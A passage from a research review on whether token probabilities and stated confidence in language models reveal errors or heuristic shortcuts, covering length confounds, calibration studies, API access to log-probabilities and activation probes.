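A closer test would ask the model to compare the lengths of two rivers when the more famous one is not the answer its own figures support. The model would reason before answering. Researchers would then compare its early confidence when it chose the famous river with its early confidence when it followed its figures, separately for right and wrong answers. None of these studies ran such a test. Even then, a model that recalled both lengths before writing a word could show the same early confidence as one that picked the famous name.

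## Is the signal measuring reasoning, or length and wording?

A confidence score can predict errors for reasons that have little to do with confidence. If wrong solutions tend to be longer than right ones, and the score tends to fall with length, wrong solutions will get lower scores even when the model was equally sure of both. The same can happen if certain words lower the score and are more common in wrong solutions.

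*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested whether length explains the apparent success of DeepConf, a method that uses token probabilities to pick out good chains of thought.

### How DeepConf works

Models often do better on hard problems if they write many chains of thought and return the most common answer, which is called majority voting. This is expensive, and a confused chain gets the same vote as a sound one. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced DeepConf to drop weak chains from the vote or stop them early. At each position t, it computes a token confidence from the probabilities of the k most likely tokens:

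Cₜ = −(1/k) Σⱼ ln pₜⱼ

Token confidence is high when the model assigns most of the probability to one token. If the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the token confidence is 3.08. If they have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 1.11. The first value is higher because the negative logarithms of the two small probabilities are large, which raises the average.

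DeepConf then averages token confidence over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens. One score for a chain is its lowest windowed average, on the theory that a single stretch of low confidence can ruin a solution. Another score uses only the last 2,048 tokens. Users can keep the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of finished chains and weight their votes by score. To save tokens, they can instead run 16 chains to set a threshold, then stop any later chain whose windowed average falls below it.

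Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf on open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-120B was right 91.8% of the time with one chain and 97.0% with a majority vote of 512. Voting with only the 10% of chains that were most confident at the end raised this to 99.9%. On another competition, the same filter lowered the model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Early stopping cut the number of tokens by up to 85%. These gains are useful but don't show what the confidence score measures, and Fu and colleagues name confident wrong chains as a key limitation.

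### The audit

Mallappa collected 8,000 chains from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, with 16 chains for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 problems from GSM8K. The audit compared right and wrong chains for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems couldn't affect the result. Excluding chains that ran out of tokens before answering, only 31 MATH500 problems and 96 GSM8K problems had both right and wrong chains.

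To account for length, Mallappa subtracted each problem's average from the score and from the logarithm of chain length. He or she then fitted a straight line to predict the adjusted score from the adjusted log length, and recalculated the AUROC using only the part of the score that the fit didn't explain.

| AUROC for right against wrong chains | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone, shorter chains ranked higher | 0.715 | 0.636 |
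| Lowest windowed confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone did better than the confidence score on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. Once length was accounted for, the score did no better than guessing on either. The MATH500 estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 31 problems (95% interval 0.37 to 0.61), so a modest signal could have gone undetected. The GSM8K interval is narrower, from 0.46 to 0.58.

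### Why longer chains get lower scores

A chain's lowest windowed average confidence can fall as the chain gets longer, even if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Suppose a coin toss sets token confidence to 10 or 12 for each block of 2,048 tokens. A chain of 2,048 tokens has one toss, so its expected lowest average is 11. A chain four times as long has four tosses, which all come up 12 only one time in 16, so its expected lowest average is about 10.1.

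| Length in tokens | Chance that the lowest average is 12 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1/2 | 11.0 |
| 4,096 | 1/4 | 10.5 |
| 8,192 | 1/16 | 10.1 |

If every correct chain has 2,048 tokens and every wrong one has 8,192, this score separates them with an AUROC of 0.72. Among chains of equal length, its AUROC is 0.5. Length could mislead a search for heuristics in the same way. If the short chains were heuristic and the long ones reasoned, high confidence would seem to detect heuristics with an AUROC of 0.72.

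The slow drift matters because, if the coin were tossed afresh for every token, each window would contain about 1,024 tens and 1,024 twelves, so its average would be close to 11. A longer chain would then have hardly any chance of a much lower windowed average.

Real token confidence drifts slowly enough for the effect to appear. Mallappa scored the first 2,048 tokens of single MATH500 chains, then the first 6,144, and found that the score fell by 0.74. Shuffling the same values into random order, which destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In an artificial series whose slow and fast fluctuations were as strong as the real ones but randomly timed, the score fell by 1.10. Slow drift can therefore produce the whole decline without any particular moment of confusion.

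This explanation fits MATH500 better than GSM8K, where 75% of the answered chains were shorter than one window. The score for those short chains is their average confidence, which was also lower in longer chains, for reasons the audit doesn't establish.

The signal fluctuated slightly more rapidly from token to token in wrong chains. After controlling for length, a score based on this fluctuation had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both datasets, which was too weak to improve the vote. Early stopping didn't help either. With half the full compute on MATH500, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.4% for the best stopping rule.

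### How far the audit reaches

Mallappa acknowledges that one model with 1.5 billion parameters can't settle the question for models up to 80 times its size. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on three larger reasoning models, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.5-27B and Magistral Small. They sorted answers to maths, science and general knowledge questions into ten groups by length and calculated the AUROC within each group. The AUROC for length alone fell from 0.69 to 0.52, as expected when the answers being compared have similar lengths. DeepConf's fell only from 0.68 to 0.66, and average entropy held up just as well.

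So token probabilities predicted errors on these models in a way that length doesn't explain. But Braun and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so differences in difficulty could explain the result. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times with a confidence of 0.9 and gets nine right, then answers a hard one ten times with a confidence of 0.6 and gets one right. Pooling the 20 answers gives an AUROC of 0.90. Within each question it is 0.5, because right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Both studies may therefore be correct, since confidence may carry information about which questions are hard but little about which of several attempts at the same question went wrong.

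In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) used the same 1.5B model as the audit but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a chain was right from its token confidences alone, and it beat DeepConf's measures on three datasets. Most of the information came from the end of the chain. But they didn't test the network with length removed, and their comparison also pools different questions. With 128 chains per question, the network's scores raised accuracy over majority voting by less than one percentage point.

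### Words that go with errors

Counting words can be another way of measuring length, because a long solution has room for more of them. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted hedges such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to MATH-500. Fewer hedges predicted a right answer with an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47 after controlling for length.

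Wording also affects the signal. In Mallappa's GSM8K chains, words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" appeared 7.7 times per thousand tokens in wrong chains and 6.9 times in right ones. Token confidence dropped sharply at each such word and recovered over about 50 tokens, in both wrong and right chains. Part of what looks like confusion is therefore a normal effect of writing words like "Wait".

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, studied the probabilities of these words rather than their counts. For each chain, they averaged each word's probability of being the first token after a blank line, where a new step usually begins. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, "Wait" had an average probability of 15.4% in right chains and 25.8% in wrong ones. The table compares three other words in this model and QwQ-32B, which was probably trained from the same base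 model.

| Word | R1-32B, right | R1-32B, wrong | QwQ-32B, right | QwQ-32B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 4.1% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| Alternatively | 3.7% | 9.0% | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| The | 5.0% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 8.5% |

The words that went with right and wrong answers differed between R1-32B and QwQ-32B. "The" went with right answers in one model and wrong answers in the other, and "wait" was the strongest sign of an error in R1-32B but wasn't among the top five in QwQ-32B. The word lists were much the same for the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of R1, so training seems to matter more than size.

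Length could also produce some of these gaps. If a model is certain to open its last paragraph with "Therefore" and never uses the word elsewhere, the average probability of "Therefore" at the start of a paragraph is 10% for a chain with ten paragraphs and 2.5% for one with 40. Difficulty is another possible cause, since hard problems make a model more likely both to reconsider its reasoning and to make errors.

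"Wait" also doesn't generally cause the errors it accompanies. When Hwang and colleagues blocked the words that went with wrong answers, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. These models apparently use such words to find and correct mistakes, so hesitation can be part of good reasoning, and the early peaks in instability may have been too.

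### Phrases that change confidence

In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) studied which phrases in a chain of thought go with a high answer probability. They gave nine models 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" after the reasoning, and recorded the probability of the chosen option. They then used Lasso regression to predict this probability from how often each phrase of one to five words appeared. Lasso penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, which leaves a short list of influential phrases. A second regression predicted whether the answer was right.

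In a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the phrases "looking options" and "options hmm" were associated with higher confidence, and "really stuck" with lower confidence. (The software had removed common words such as "at" and "the".) In Nemotron, "final answer" was associated with higher confidence. The same phrase often had opposite effects in different models. Most of the phrases that predicted confidence in the two DeepSeek-R1 models had no weight in the regression for accuracy, so wording can correlate with confidence without any visible link to correctness.

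Some of the phrases associated with lower confidence, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "km upstream", mostly identify a kind of problem rather than a style of writing. The regression can't separate the effect of writing "km upstream" from the effect of facing a question about boats.

To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told each model in one run to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and in another run to use them. The table shows five of the nine models.

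| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, avoiding phrases | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, avoiding phrases | Calibration error, using phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Llama | 62% | 25% | 0.245 | 0.079 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3 | 76% | 83% | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 |
| Qwen2.5 | 27% | 50% | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 |
| Phi-4 mini | 66% | 65% | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 | 38% | 28% | 0.121 | 0.146 | 0.148 |

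Avoiding the phrases lowered calibration error in seven of the nine models, but accuracy fell in four models, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that this works without loss of performance. R1 Llama's accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing, and its calibration error looks excellent only because its confidence fell sharply too.

It is also doubtful that these phrases cause overconfidence. If they did, telling models to use them should have worsened calibration, but calibration improved in five of the nine models. Any new instruction may change how a model reasons, whatever phrases it names. The experiment does show that changing the instructions can greatly alter both confidence and accuracy.

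### What answer options do to overconfidence

The format of a question can change apparent overconfidence even more than wording does. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice, first with no options and then with the right answer and three plausible wrong ones. It measured stated confidence, not token probability. With options, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its calibration error fell from 0.450 to 0.037. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 5% to 44% and its calibration error fell from 0.810 to 0.361.

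Guessing produces part of this change. A model that knows 10% of the answers and always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.80 without options. With four options it can guess the rest, which raises its accuracy to 32.5% and lowers its calibration error to 0.575, even though its knowledge and confidence haven't changed. Guessing alone would have raised GPT-4o's accuracy to only about 51%, so the options must also have helped it recognise right answers or rule out wrong ones. Wrong options sometimes misled the models. GPT-4o got 137 questions wrong with options that it had got right without them, while the options helped it on 1,569.

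*CaliDist* (2026) instead adds distractors to the prompt and uses the resulting shifts in answer and confidence to adjust the model's original confidence.

Guessing also limits how well any score can rank answers. Althoubi assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options, and that nothing in its output distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If its accuracy is a and the chance of a lucky guess is c, it knows a share K = (a − c)/(1 − c) of the answers. The highest possible AUROC for errors is then:

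K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

The first term covers right answers the model knew, which a perfect score ranks above every wrong answer. The second covers lucky guesses, which can only tie with wrong answers. On a set of four-option science questions, Gemma-3-12B was right 38.6% of the time, so K is 0.18 and the ceiling is 0.735. Agreement between its repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.605, which is much closer to this ceiling than to 1.

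### Controls for a sound test

These results suggest five controls for an experiment on whether token probability can separate heuristic answers from reasoned ones:

1. Compare chains of similar length, and report how well length alone separates the two groups. Dividing a score by the number of tokens isn't enough. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work in which scores designed to be independent of length still depended on it. ConfLens, which plots confidence against the share of reasoning completed, needs the same check.
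2. Match difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. If a model answers one river question 20 times and follows fame in some replies and its own figures in others, difficulty can't explain a difference between them.
3. Keep the answer format fixed. A set of heuristic answers to multiple-choice questions and a set of reasoned answers to open questions would differ in probability for reasons unrelated to method.
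4. Shuffle the options and ask again. Althoubi cites a test in which shuffling lowered the accuracy of majority votes from 50% to 29%, so much of the models' agreement had been about an option's position. Position is also a heuristic, and it needs its own label.
5. Score the answer tokens separately from the reasoning. In a chain of 3,761 tokens, the average length on MATH500, lowering one answer token's probability from 1 to 0.01 changes the average log-probability by about 0.001.

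Even when the answer is scored separately, its token probabilities reflect the reasoning before it. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this in models that handle both images and text. Reasoning made the models more confident in their answers, but longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length couldn't explain the increase. The paper attributes the increase to commitment to what the model had already written. Common words and familiar answers also start with higher probabilities, so the two groups should have similar answers where possible.

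Controlling for length can also discard real evidence, because length can depend on how the model reached its answer. A model that copies a hint may write a short chain because it has nothing to work out, while confusion may lead a model to write a long one. Researchers should therefore report results both with and without the length control. A signal that disappears under the control may still be useful for flagging answers, but counting tokens would work as well and doesn't require access to probabilities.

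## How much does the answer depend on the model?

Most measurements of token probability come from small open models or from models that OpenAI released in 2024. These results might not hold for models that are larger, were trained differently or reason for longer before answering. Some companies also withhold token probabilities, so outside researchers can't check whether the results hold for their models.

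Pawitan and Holmes found a large difference between two models from the same company, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. They tested both on the 250 arguments and on 187 questions about causes, such as whether a nurse's mistake caused a dying man's death. Each answer could be reduced to one keyword ("yes", "no", "valid" or "invalid"), so they could compare the keyword's probability with what the model did next.

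Within each model, a more probable keyword was more likely to be right, and the model was more likely to keep it when asked to think again. Accuracy was still well below the probability unless the probability exceeded 0.99999. But the model with higher probabilities changed its answers more often, so ranking the two models by probability would have given the wrong order for how likely each was to keep its answers. On the arguments, GPT-4o's keywords had a median probability of 0.93 and it changed 18% of its answers, while GPT-4-turbo's had a median above 0.995 and it changed 88%.

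The wording of the request mattered too. On the causal questions, GPT-4-turbo kept 39% of its answers after a plain request to think again. It kept 65% when the researchers first asked how confident it was and then explained that they always ask for a second check. Token probability was only weakly related to stated confidence. In both models, the median probability was above 0.97 whether the stated confidence was at least 95 or lower.

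### Size

Larger models made more use of their own numbers in the study by Lehmann and colleagues. But they were no better at recognising strangers in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, and Gai and colleagues found more premature confidence in larger Qwen3 models on chemistry questions. These studies measured different things, so together they don't show a single effect of model size.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, offer a cleaner comparison, though of stated confidence rather than token probability. They tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. Two of the models were versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger one was more accurate on all five sets that required an answer; the sixth only asked the models to rate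 answers that the researchers supplied. The larger model's calibration error was lower on five of the six sets, by at most 0.06, and higher on the other (0.19 compared with 0.14).

Pawitan and Holmes suggest that larger models may change their answers more readily. Mistral Large 2 changed its answers far more often than the original Mistral Large, which they assume was smaller. On the arguments, the original GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers, while GPT-4o, which they guess is smaller, changed 18%. Neither pair is good evidence about size, because the companies may also have changed the training between versions.

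### Training after pretraining

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to give responses that people prefer. Many also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Michael and colleagues cite work from 2023 suggesting that preference training may make models' stated confidence too high, which could happen if people prefer confident answers.

A simple calculation shows how much preference training can raise token probabilities. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best new probability of an answer a is then:

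p_new(a) ∝ p_old(a) × exp(r(a)/β)

Here r(a) is the reward for answer a. As an illustration, suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives one a probability of 0.7. If that answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the other's and β is 0.25, training multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to about 0.95. If such answers are right 70% of the time, a model that was well calibrated before training is now overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

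Preference training doesn't change how answers rank by probability if every preferred answer has the same advantage in reward. But suppose people like familiar-sounding answers, so a heuristic answer with a probability of 0.6 has twice the reward advantage of a reasoned answer with a probability of 0.8. If training raises the heuristic answer to 0.99, it raises the reasoned one only to 0.97. Preference training could therefore make heuristic answers look more certain than reasoned ones, even if they looked less certain before.

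The eleven-model study includes a rough test of how reinforcement learning affects calibration. DeepSeek built V3, a chat model, and R1, a reasoning model, from the same base model, but used much more reinforcement learning to train R1. On science questions, both were right about 97% of the time, but R1's calibration error was 0.04 and V3's was 0.11. On reading questions, R1's error was 0.10 and V3's was 0.24. V3 was underconfident on the reading questions, where its stated confidence was 73% and its accuracy was 95%. On true-or-false questions, the two were about equally well calibrated.

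So R1's additional training didn't make its stated confidence generally worse. But R1 also writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and the comparison can't separate the effects of training and reasoning. It also doesn't cover token probabilities, because DeepSeek's service returned none that the researchers could use. A direct test would measure one model's token probabilities before and after each stage of training, on answers already labelled as heuristic or reasoned.

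LifeEval, one of the six sets, is designed to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model guesses when an American of a given age and sex will die, then states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real chance comes from life tables. Stated confidence averaged 34% for the one-year range, where the real chance was about 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where the real chance was 92%. The five reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty much better than the six chat models did. The correlation between stated confidence and the real chance averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

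Memorisation may explain part of that advantage. An automatic check found strong signs that R1 had used specific values from the life tables in 72% of its responses, compared with under 1% for V3. But memorised tables don't explain the whole difference, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 were also well calibrated, with errors of 0.04 and 0.06, and the check found almost no such signs in their responses.

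### Reasoning before the answer

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how written reasoning changes the probability a model assigns to the answer letter it chooses. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters on MMLU, which has more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once with only a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning.

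Reasoning raised the models' accuracy, and it raised the average probability of the chosen letter in all seven. Better accuracy might explain some of the rise in probability, since right answers tend to have higher probabilities. But the average probability also rose among wrong answers, and by more than among right ones.

The table gives the calibration errors. The last two columns cover only questions on which a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning. Its accuracy on those questions is the same either way, so any change in calibration comes from the probabilities.

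| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Direct, same letter | With reasoning, same letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

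When the answer letter stayed the same, reasoning made calibration worse in every model. Calibration error rose by 0.15 in the two Llama models but by only 0.02 in Gemma and the two OpenAI models. Across all questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were better calibrated with reasoning because their accuracy rose more than their confidence.

Fu and colleagues explain the rise by noting that the letter's probability depends on the reasoning as well as the question. If the reasoning supports an option, that option becomes the likely next token. The probability of an answer over all the chains of thought a model might write is:

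P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

Suppose 60% of a model's chains support B and 40% support C, and after each chain the model gives the supported letter a probability of 0.99. Averaged over all chains, B has a probability of about 0.60. But someone who reads a single response sees 0.99, whether the letter is B or C, because the final letter's probability doesn't include the uncertainty about which chain the model writes.

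The probability may rise more for wrong answers partly because right answers start closer to 1 and have less room to rise. Suppose reasoning raises the average probability from 0.90 to 0.98 for right answers and from 0.60 to 0.90 for wrong ones. The second rise is almost four times as large, but the odds grow by similar factors, 5.4 and 6. So the result doesn't show that reasoning has a stronger effect on a model's confidence when the answer is wrong. The narrower gap between right and wrong answers could still mislead a user, although the ranking of the answers might not change. Fu and colleagues didn't report AUROCs, which measure how well the probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones.

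In one example, the model's written reasoning didn't support its correct answer. Asked which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, the model wrote that all four were symptoms, including a slow heartbeat, and then correctly chose the slow heartbeat. It gave that option a probability about 10 percentage points higher than it did without the reasoning, although nothing in the reasoning favoured it. In another example, a coherent but mistaken argument led to a wrong answer with a probability of 94%, compared with more than 99% when the reasoning was right. The final probability can therefore still carry some information, though these are only two selected cases.

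The probability rose in nearly every subject, with the largest increases mostly in science. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it, but the models still became much more confident in their wrong answers.

Pawitan and Holmes saw a similar effect on persistence. When they had the models plan and follow a reasoning structure, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2 became much less likely to change their answers, while GPT-4o behaved about the same.

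Researchers studying heuristics could easily mistake this effect for a difference in how the model chose its answers. If the heuristic answers were direct and the reasoned answers followed a chain of thought, the reasoned answers would probably have higher probabilities even if the model had chosen both in the same way.

Writing out reasoning before answering may also affect whether token probability is more useful than stated confidence. Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated than token probability for GPT-4o and the two Llama 3.1 models. These models wrote their reasoning first and often named the answer in it, which the researchers warn distorts the token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had models give only a letter and a number, and found that token probability predicted errors much better than stated confidence. The studies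 used different measures, but token probability may have the largest advantage when models answer directly.

### Stated confidence in newer models

Hu and colleagues tested more recent models on their questions about pairs of similar scientists, and recorded the models' stated confidence but not token probability. They ran each model with less and more reasoning. They separately asked each model whether the deciding fact was true of each scientist, which shows how many errors the model made despite knowing both facts.

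| Model | Reasoning | Error rate | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 72 | 62 | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 88 | 74 | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 85 | 85 | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 93 | 86 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 97 | 76 | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 99 | 93 | 80% |
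| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 91 | 84 | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 91 | 81 | 53% |

The gap between right and wrong answers ranged from 21 points for Gemini with low reasoning to none for DeepSeek with reasoning off. No single cutoff would suit every model. With low reasoning, Claude's average confidence when it was right was lower than the average for wrong answers in all seven other set-ups. (Gemini's low error rates may be partly due to its role in writing the questions.)

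Michael and colleagues found the same problem on 86 logic questions from a law school admission test. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 86%, but its accuracy was 36%. For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, stated confidence averaged 82% and accuracy was 97%.

More reasoning also changed the mix of remaining errors. Between low and high reasoning, the errors Claude made despite knowing both facts fell by 84%, from 424 to 66, while its other errors fell by 58%, from 275 to 116. GPT-5.2's errors changed much less. Tong and colleagues' results suggest that uncertainty is a better sign of ignorance than of a shortcut. If so, the same detector could work better on Claude with high reasoning than on Gemini, which knew both facts in about four fifths of its errors.

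Hu and colleagues suggest that in these questions the models follow links between a person and a particular award, institution or role. The shortcut doesn't seem to be fame. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but all eight set-ups had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. A detector tested only on a preference for famous names might therefore miss shortcuts based on these links.

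### Who can see the probabilities

Users of closed models, which they can't run themselves, depend on what the company returns, and newer models often return less.

OpenAI's older models give fairly broad access to token probabilities. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user confirmed that GPT-4.1 nano accepts a request for 20 alternative tokens at each position. Users reported more mixed results for later models in another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of each token they generated. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five alternatives, while the other three returned a server error when users requested two or more. One user later got 20 from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from GPT-5.4 mini. Other models in the GPT-5 series returned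 the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

OpenAI says in its guide to reasoning models that users can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. If the restriction in that error message still applies, these models return no log-probabilities. OpenAI also hides the reasoning text and offers only a summary, so outsiders can't measure how confidence changes during the reasoning. Support varies between models, according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, so researchers have to check each one.

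Google offered log-probabilities for its Gemini models, then withdrew them for Gemini 3. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them on Google's cloud service and presented them as a view into the model's reasoning, which overstates what they show. A user reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that they had worked for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro and then stopped. When J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities, by design. Users disagree about whether Gemini 2.5 still returns them.

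Anthropic lets developers send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format. According to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this interface silently ignores most unsupported fields, and the Chinese version, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as ignored. A developer who asks for probabilities this way therefore gets an ordinary reply without them and no error message.

The number of alternative tokens reported with log-probabilities limits which measures a researcher can use. The chosen token's log-probability is enough to calculate the answer probability, but not the entropy. For example, if a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.7 on a question with four options, the entropy is about 0.61 nats if one other letter has the remaining 0.3, and 0.94 nats if the other three share it equally. ConfLens also needs a way to interrupt the reasoning and force an answer.

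### What remains untested

The table separates evidence about token probability from evidence about stated confidence.

| Study | Models | Signal | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, five small open models | Answer probability | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Rose with reasoning in all seven, more for wrong answers |
| Pawitan and Holmes | GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo | Answer probability | Causal questions, logical arguments | Rose with accuracy and persistence within each model, but was usually too high |
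| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B | Answer probability after reasoning | Five question sets | Usually slightly worse calibrated than stated confidence |
| Michael and colleagues | Eleven models | Stated confidence | Six question sets | 88% confidence, 79% accuracy |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Stated confidence | Choosing between similar scientists | 0 to 21 points lower when wrong |

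None of these studies tested whether token probability separates heuristic answers from reasoned ones. They provide no token probabilities for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V3.2. They also don't cover the GPT-6 models, Claude models newer than Sonnet 4.6, or Gemini models newer than 3.1 Pro. Braun and colleagues measured token probabilities in newer open models, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, but only to predict errors.

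Outside researchers could run the missing test on those open models, and perhaps on GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. The GPT-5.4 result might not hold with reasoning switched on, since reasoning can change both the answer and its probability.

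## What other evidence can settle the cases that probability leaves open?

Suppose a model reads a patient's history and answers "lupus" with a probability of 0.98. The blood tests support that diagnosis, but the history also mentions that a neighbour has lupus, which is irrelevant because the disease isn't contagious. The model may have used the tests, or it may have repeated the name of a disease it had just read. The answer is correct and highly probable either way, so to find out which happened, researchers can look inside the network, or change the question and see what happens to the answer.

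### A second signal, after the answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, explain why token probability alone can't show a model that its own answer is wrong. If a model always writes its most probable token, the signal that selected the answer necessarily ranks it above the alternatives. To reject that answer, the model needs a second signal, computed at least partly in another way. They compare this to a person who can't recall a fact but can still recognise that a suggested answer is wrong. The argument applies only to rival answers to the same question. The probability of the chosen answer varies from one question to another, so it can still predict errors.

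They looked for a second signal in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They had it answer 7,227 general knowledge questions and state its confidence, then showed it each answer again and asked it to judge whether the answer was right and give a second one. They recorded the network's activations at the line break directly after the first answer, when the network has processed the question and the answer but not the instruction to check it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) had already linked this position to stated confidence. In its experiments, copying the activations at this position from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the model's stated confidence in the second.

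In the newer study, a linear probe trained on these activations predicted whether the model would accept or reject its own answer. Among wrong answers, log-probability predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence reached 0.74. The probe reached 0.96, or 0.89 in another of the paper's analyses.

However, the model approved 68% of its wrong answers, as well as 98% of its right ones. Its stated confidence predicted whether the first answer was right no better than log-probability did (0.74 against 0.76). Stated confidence can do much worse in other models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes questions on which it was near chance while probes reached 0.6 to 0.8.

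To test whether the model uses the signal, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which nearly abolished the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activation at the line break in a single layer recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only that activation had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. At some later positions, a probe could read the signal but restoring it changed nothing, so a probe can find information that the model doesn't use there. The main findings also held for Qwen 2.5 7B.

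All of this concerns errors. The lupus diagnosis is right, so a good error signal should not flag it, even if the model copied it from the sentence about the neighbour. The second signal could also have the same weakness as the first, since a cue that makes an answer likely may also make it look like a good fit.

It might help more when a model has the deciding fact but fails to use it, as in many of the errors on Hu and colleagues' scientist questions. The results offer weak support for this. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and the probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.61, while log-probability and stated confidence were near chance. However, the study didn't vary any cues.

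### Reading commitment from activations

Boppana and colleagues instead probed for the answer that a reasoning model will eventually give. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, much as linear probes also failed to pick out strangers when surnames were a strong cue. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's activations. They compared the attention probes with forced answers and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the reasoning so far and reported whether it had reached an answer.

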